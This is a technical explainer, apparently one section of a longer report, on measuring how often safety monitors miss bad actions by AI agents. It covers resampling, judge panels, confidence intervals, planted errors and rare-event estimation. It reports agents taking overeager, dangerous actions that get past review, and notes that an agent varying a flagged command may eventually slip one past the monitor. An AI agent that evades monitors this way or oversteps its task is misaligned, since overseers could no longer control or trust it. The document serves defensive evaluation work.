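The formula also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss each bad draw. If the monitor is consistent, exact repeats are safer than the formula suggests, as in the earlier example of an agent that proposes one bad action three times. But if the agent keeps varying the command, the monitor may eventually miss one version.

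### Limiting the number of redraws

An operator rarely knows q for a given situation, but repeated flags are evidence that it is high. Suppose q is 1% in 99% of situations and 90% in the other 1%, and the monitor has the same miss and false alarm rates as before.

| Flags before an action passes | Chance that the accepted action is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% |
| 1 | 4.7% |
| 2 | 43% |
| 3 | 63% |

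After two flags, an action that passes is almost as likely to be bad as good. If the operator allows one redraw and then stops, only 0.6% of all decisions go to a person, and 87% of those come from situations where the agent is usually wrong. One redraw is enough to remove most false alarms, so a limit of two draws would be reasonable in this example. In practice, the right limit depends on how q varies, which the operator has to measure.

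Data from mathematics show the same pattern. For *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. Accepted answers were wrong more often for problems that had needed more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) uses a similar model with easy and hard tasks, and Iyengar reports that the best number of attempts there was often small.

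Once the agent reaches the limit, something about the situation should change. The user can supply missing information if asked, though users who approve nearly everything add little protection. *QED* (2026), a system that writes mathematical proofs, changes its approach. It might allow three attempts at a proof before revising the plan, and two revisions before dividing the problem in a new way. After three divisions, it stops.

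Replacing a flagged action may not help, even when the warning signal is very good. Sethi gives the average gain from one replacement as er − (1 − e)h, where e is the share of flagged actions that are bad, r is the chance that a replacement fixes a bad action, and h is the chance that it turns an acceptable action into a bad one. Replacement is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the resources it uses.

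For example, e was about 0.5% under the any-flag rule with five independent monitors. If the agent makes the flagged errors only 1% of the time, r is 99%, and with h at one in 10,000, the operator prevents one bad action for about every 200 replacements. If the agent makes those errors 90% of the time, r is 10%, and preventing one bad action takes about 2,500 replacements.

In one of Sethi's tests, a program reworded the prompt three times and replaced the agent's action if fewer than half of the new answers matched it. Agreement separated successful runs from failed ones with a score of 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. But replacing actions did not change the outcome of any run, and it used more than four times as many model calls.

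This doesn't prove that replacement is useless. In a later test on arithmetic problems with a larger model, replacement could have fixed only four errors in the initial answers, but a statistically significant result required at least six changed outcomes, so even a perfect method would have failed. An operator who evaluates resampling should therefore first count the agent's initial errors, and also count how often the system replaces an action.

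### Choosing the highest-scoring draw

An operator could draw several actions and run the one that a panel of judges scores highest, instead of running the first that passes. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that the winner tends to be an action the judges have overrated, because each score combines the action's quality with the judges' error. This happens even if the agent is not trying to fool anyone.

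Averaging several judges' scores does not remove the errors they share. If J judges have error variance σ² and their errors have average correlation ρ, the panel's average error has variance v = σ²(1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J. The number of effective votes is derived from this same expression.

Afrin and Shihab prove that, under a condition that rules out very frequent extreme errors, the panel overrates the best-scoring of K candidates by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any constant error that affects all candidates equally. With five judges, a correlation of 0.5 and σ equal to 1, this limit is 1.29 for four candidates and 2.04 for 32. However many similar judges are added, the limit for 32 candidates would not fall below 1.86, because the shared error remains.

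Comparing the judges' scores can't reveal this shared error. If every judge overrates a candidate by the same amount, its scores match those of a better candidate scored correctly. The operator needs outside evidence, such as a software test or known bad actions, to tell the two apart.

Afrin and Shihab also had panels of judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 arithmetic problems. This was a hard test because a very small model had written the answers and only about 3% were correct. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for 37% of the problems. Using their average score, five judges picked a correct answer for 10% of all the problems, about three percentage points more than a typical single judge.

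Choosing the highest-scoring action can still be better than accepting any action above a threshold. Iyengar shows that, with many candidates, which method is better depends on whether correct answers are more common among the very highest scores than among all those above the threshold. An operator can check this with labelled examples, looking especially at the highest-scoring bad actions.

### Failed calls that stay in the record

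The replacement formula assumes that q stays the same from one draw to the next, but a failed attempt can change it. Agents usually keep a record of each failed call and its error message, on the theory that the model will avoid the same mistake. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found the opposite in six small models. When the models chose among four actions, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards.

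Most of this increase came from having the call's text in the record. When Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement, about 83% of the effect remained. More detailed error messages made almost no difference, but quoting the failed call again in the message made repetition more likely.

Gumaan then let one of the models work through 24 simulated office tasks with different ways of recording failures.

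| Record before the next attempt | Failed calls that repeat an earlier failed call | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Failed call and error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| No trace of the failed call | 80% | 33% |
| Description of the failure without the call | 16% | 33% |
| Failed call and error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

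Deleting the failed call gave the worst result. The model always chose its most likely output, so once the record was back in its earlier state, it produced the same call again. Sampling at random avoids this problem because the next output can differ even if the record is the same. Replacing the call with a short description keeps the reason for the failure and reduces repetition, but neither this nor blocking exact repeats solved more tasks. The differences in success are uncertain because there were only 24 tasks.

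The six models had between 135 million and 1.7 billion parameters, far fewer than today's leading agent models. The effect was weaker in larger models of the same family, and Gumaan warns against extrapolating from these small models. The failures were also tool errors, not flags from a monitor. But an agent's retries in general software work may not be independent either. Earlier research that Gumaan cites found that assuming independence overstated the chance of success within three attempts by 17.4 percentage points.

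An operator can measure the effect by sampling the next action with and without the blocked call in the record. The effect could matter a great deal for replacement. If q rose from 6% to 54%, as in Gumaan's small models, the share of accepted actions that are bad would rise from 1.3% to 19% with the same monitor.

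## Measuring a miss rate that is close to zero

Suppose a developer tests five monitors on the same 100 bad actions, finds that each misses 20, and reports a joint miss rate of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%. The test supports the individual miss rates, but multiplying them assumes the monitors' misses are independent, which the developer hasn't checked. Counting the actions that all five monitors missed would be better. Even if there were none, 100 actions would be too few to rule out a joint miss rate of nearly 3%, about ninety times the multiplied figure. Forecasts that allow for correlation can also be too low, as when Chen's 67 models all failed together about 2.5 times as often as the pairwise data predicted.

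Multiplying the monitors' miss rates gives the joint miss rate if each rate is measured on the actions that the earlier monitors missed. If the first monitor misses 20% of bad actions, the second misses 45% of those, and the third misses 60% of what remains, the joint miss rate is 0.2 × 0.45 × 0.6, or 5.4%, however correlated the monitors are. The later monitors' miss rates are hard to measure because few actions remain. Of 1,000 bad actions, only 90 would reach the third monitor.

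### No misses in n bad actions

If the true joint miss rate is p, a test on n independent bad actions produces no misses with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is roughly 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. For example, if a test on 3,000 bad actions produces no misses, the 95% upper limit on the joint miss rate is about 0.1%. The table shows how many bad actions a developer needs to test, including when one or two get through.

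| Joint miss rate to rule out | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.032% | 9,400 | 14,800 | 19,700 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |

If one in 10,000 of an agent's actions is bad, the agent has to take about 30 million actions to produce 3,000 bad ones, and somebody then has to recognise them.

The bad actions must also be varied. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, testers ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each against Anthropic's agents with automated review on, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. These were attacks, but the same arithmetic applies to accidents. If the 720 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.4%. If repeating a scenario always gave the same result, there would be only 72 independent observations and the limit would be 4%.

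A test also loses its value if the developer keeps adjusting the monitors until they catch everything in it. The safety company Apollo Research tested Anthropic's monitor on synthetic attacks, then checked the improved version on a second set that Anthropic never saw.

### When a few bad actions get through

The Clopper–Pearson interval gives a lower and an upper limit for the miss rate. If the true rate were at the upper limit, a test would produce the number of misses the developer saw, or fewer, only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the lower limit, a test would produce that number, or more, only 2.5% of the time. Statisticians call the interval exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of the usual bell-curve approximation, which fails near zero and gives an interval of zero width when there are no misses.

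Suppose two of 3,000 bad actions get past every monitor, an observed miss rate of 0.067%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 0.008% to 0.24%, a thirtyfold range, so the developer can't claim a rate below 0.1% even though the observed rate is lower. The upper limit is 0.24% because a test at that rate would produce 7.2 misses on average, and there would be only a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. At the lower limit, the test would produce 0.24 misses on average, with a 2.5% chance of two or more.

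With no misses, the rule of three gives a one-sided 95% upper limit of about 3/n. The two-sided 95% interval has a slightly higher upper limit of about 3.7/n.

### Planted errors

Few operators have thousands of real bad actions. Anthropic collected its 52 overeager actions from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. This set may be too easy for monitors because it omits errors that nobody noticed.

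The alternative is to plant errors. In mutation testing, software engineers make many copies of a program, each with one small change, such as a plus sign turned into a minus. They then count how many of these mutants their tests detect. A developer could do the same for an agent by taking acceptable actions and changing the folder, recipient or amount, much as Ghafouri did with clinical records.

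Planted errors take little effort to produce, but monitors may catch them more easily than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 AI models on reviewing code that describes computer hardware. Each model judged two faulty versions of each of 42 designs, one with a real error that an AI model had made while trying to write the design and one with a planted error. In 504 reviews of each kind, the models missed the real error 28 times (5.6%) and the planted error 9 times (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that this is because a planted error changes one visible symbol, while a real error is part of code that a model generated to look right. An agent's plausible but mistaken command could easily be harder to catch for the same reason. The threefold difference is uncertain because there were only 42 designs, though ten of the 12 models missed more real errors than planted ones.

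Older evidence from software is mixed. Andrews (2005) found that machine-made mutants resembled real faults, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. *Efficiently Finding Higher-Order Mutants* (2020) cites a result by Just and colleagues that 73% of real faults are coupled to mutants, which roughly means that tests that detect those mutants also detect the fault. The other 27% have no matching mutant. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) suggests that standard mutations may include too many simple arithmetic and logic errors and too few errors in algorithms.

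Any difference between the miss rates for planted and real errors grows when several monitors have to miss the same error. If each of three independent monitors misses real errors three times as often as planted ones, all three together miss real errors 27 times as often as planted ones. Developers should therefore model planted errors on real incidents and report results for the two kinds separately.

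Wrong labels also matter more as misses become rarer. In six of the 120 designs that Mahmud first collected, the code labeled faulty worked correctly and failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six produced half of all the apparent misses. In a test on 3,000 bad actions, three such labels alone could produce an apparent miss rate of 0.1%.

Rechecking only the misses would bias the measured miss rate, because monitors also make some catches for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 missed just 1.8% of the faulty designs in Mahmud's final set, but it also rejected 59% of the correct ones. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but identified the actual fault in only 41%. Developers should also check a sample of catches to see whether the monitor flagged them for the right reason.

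### Estimating how many errors nobody found

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between the real errors two monitors catch to estimate how many both missed. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations. They mark and release one catch, then check what share of a second catch is marked. Software engineers have applied the method to inspections, in which several people separately read the same design or code and compare their lists of faults.

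Suppose one monitor finds 40 confirmed errors and another finds 30, including 24 of those 40, or 60%. If the second monitor also found 60% of all errors, the total is 30/0.6, or 50. In general, the estimate is n₁n₂/m, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of errors each monitor found and m is the number both found. Together the monitors found 40 + 30 − 24, or 46, so both missed about 4.

Positive correlation between the monitors' misses makes this estimate too low. The second monitor does better on errors that the first one found than on the rest, so 60% overstates its overall catch rate. If there were actually 60 errors, the second monitor would have found 60% of the first monitor's 40 but only 30% of the other 20. The correlation would be about 0.28, and both monitors would have missed 14 errors instead of the estimated 4.

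Capture–recapture can be tested on Anthropic's experiment with human testers, where the total number of dangerous commands is known. From the numbers of commands that the monitor, the testers and both blocked, the method estimates 937 × 143/137, or 978 dangerous commands, of which 35 escaped both. There were actually 1,053, and 110 escaped both, about three times the estimate, even though the correlation between the monitor's and the testers' blocks was only 0.09.

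The method also can't count a shared blind spot, because errors that neither monitor can find don't affect any of the three numbers. If the monitors tend to miss the same errors, the estimate is best read as a rough minimum, useful as a warning but not as proof of safety. Gorbett and colleagues' count of shared contradictions is also a minimum, though it doesn't require anyone to confirm the errors. If the monitors tend to miss different errors, capture–recapture can overestimate the total.

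### Reviewing actions that passed

An operator can also draw a random sample of the actions that every monitor passed and review them later. The sample can include errors that nobody thought to plant, and the delay may make errors easier to spot, since by then a file may be missing or a customer may have complained. But the reviewer can miss errors too, so finding none is weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

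Random samples also have to be very large. In the million-action example, about 980,000 actions pass five monitors under the any-flag rule. If a reviewer examines 3,000 of these and finds no errors, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1%, or about 980 bad actions. The agent was expected to propose only 100 bad actions, so the review provides almost no information about the miss rate. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than ten got through, the reviewer would have to examine about a quarter of a million actions.

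Risk-weighted sampling selects a larger share of the actions that are hard to undo or whose monitor results were less certain. To get an unbiased estimate, the operator divides each error found by the probability that its action entered the sample. Suppose 10,000 of the 980,000 actions are high-risk, and a reviewer examines half of them and one in 200 of the others, or 9,850 in all. Three errors found in the high-risk group count as six. If the reviewer finds none among the 4,850 low-risk actions, the best estimate for that group is zero, but the upper limit is still about 600 errors. Risk weighting is therefore good for finding errors where the operator expects them, but it provides little reassurance about the rest. The operator should still sample some low-risk actions, since the risk ranking may underrate the same actions that the monitors misjudge.

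Finding errors and estimating their rate can require different samples. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that passed a brief test to decide which to test further on a fixed budget. The ranking is meant to find hidden failures without first estimating how likely each one is. The number of errors found this way does not give a miss rate unless each action's probability of selection is known.

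### Estimating rare errors from small samples

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) calculates that measuring a failure rate of one in 100,000 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about ten million runs. Several recent methods need far fewer runs because they make failures more common during the test and then correct the estimate to account for this.

Kim and colleagues varied the inputs, giving three small models school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. They found that a few values caused most of the failures. In one problem, 82% of one model's failures came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. Their program learns which values cause failures and samples them more often. To correct for this, it multiplies each failure by the input's original probability divided by its new one. This method, called importance sampling, reduced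 the number of runs needed by a factor of up to 156. It suits problems that a program can vary systematically and mark automatically, but many agent tasks do not allow this.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They then weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If an agent makes a particular bad deletion once in 10,000 draws and an altered copy makes it once in five, 1,000 draws from the copy contain about 200 such deletions. Each has a weight of 0.0005, so the estimate is 200 × 0.0005/1,000, or one in 10,000. Angell and colleagues estimated rates of about that size from 500 samples.

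This works only if the altered model makes the same errors as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the altered model rarely makes some of these errors, their weights become so large that the estimate can fail completely.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied an error much like an agent's accidents. A model had to write code that compares two secret tokens and always takes the same time, but it occasionally wrote an ordinary comparison, which can leak information about the secret. Two thousand runs typically produced no failures before or after training against this error, so it was impossible to tell from them whether the training had helped. They reversed the training's effect on the model's word probabilities, and went further in that direction until the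 error was common. They then used the resulting failures to estimate the original rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of a direct measurement. With about 1,000 labelled runs, the method could estimate rates near one in 100,000. But it needs the full word probabilities of both versions of the model, which a company that rents a closed model usually can't get.

Extrapolation does not require changing the model. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimated each test query's probability of producing an unwanted behaviour. They defined pₙ as the threshold that only one query in n exceeds. For large n, −ln(−ln pₙ) is roughly linear in ln n, so they fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within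 a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough for an early warning but not nearly accurate enough to support a claim that the miss rate is 0.1%.

Jones and colleagues assumed that the test queries came from the same distribution as those in real use. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) state in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that their estimates apply to the artificial prompts they generated, not to real use. Their method needs only a model's answers. It breaks a rare event into stages of increasing severity and multiplies the probabilities of reaching each stage from the one before. This is valid for the same reason as multiplying monitors' miss rates when each rate is measured on the errors that earlier monitors missed.

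*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's method of taking past conversations from real use, having a new model write the next response, and counting misbehaviour. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, at 1.7 cases per 100,000 instead of 35.2, apparently because the test environment differed from the real one. The sample size also limits what this method can find. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

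These experiments measured how often models misbehave, not how often their errors get past monitors. A developer could adapt the methods by counting an action as a failure only if it is bad and every monitor misses it. But an altered agent may make cruder errors that are easier to catch, and importance sampling corrects for this only if the subtler errors also appear in the sample.

### Why estimates expire

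A miss rate can change when the agent's tasks change. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested Claude Code's automated review on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cleaning up branches without saying which ones. The system let through 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%), compared with the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real overeager actions. Fifty-one of those 115 actions never reached the checking model, largely because the system does not review edits to project files. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording of a query could change the probability of a harmful answer by orders of magnitude.

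Updating a monitor can introduce new misses. After Anthropic improved its monitor against Apollo's attacks, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If no other monitor caught these newly missed attacks, they alone would raise a joint miss rate from 0.1% to about 2%.

Improving the agent can also raise the miss rate. In the earlier mixture of 90 easy errors and ten hard ones, five checks by the same monitor left 6.6 of the 100 uncaught. If a better agent makes only nine of the easy errors but all ten hard ones, the number uncaught stays the same, but the miss rate rises from 6.6% to 35%. An operator should therefore track the number of uncaught errors per million actions as well as the miss rate.

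Rates can drift even without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to instructions and other settings during that time may explain some of the variation. To detect drift, an operator can rerun a fixed set of bad actions after every update and regularly add new ones from recent work.

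### What a credible claim must report

A claim that a set of monitors has a very low miss rate should include:

1. The versions of the agent and monitors, their instructions, the rule for combining flags, and any actions that skip review.
2. The definition of a bad action, who applied it, and how they checked both misses and catches for wrong labels.
3. The number of bad actions in the test, how many were distinct, and which were real or planted, with separate results for each kind of error.
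4. The number of bad actions that the complete system failed to stop, with an exact interval that allows for related cases.
5. The false alarm rate on ordinary actions at the same settings.
6. Whether the people who tuned the monitors had seen the test actions.
7. The assumptions behind any extrapolation, and a comparison with direct counts at a rate high enough to measure.
8. The date of the test, and which changes to the agent, its tasks or the monitors require a new one.
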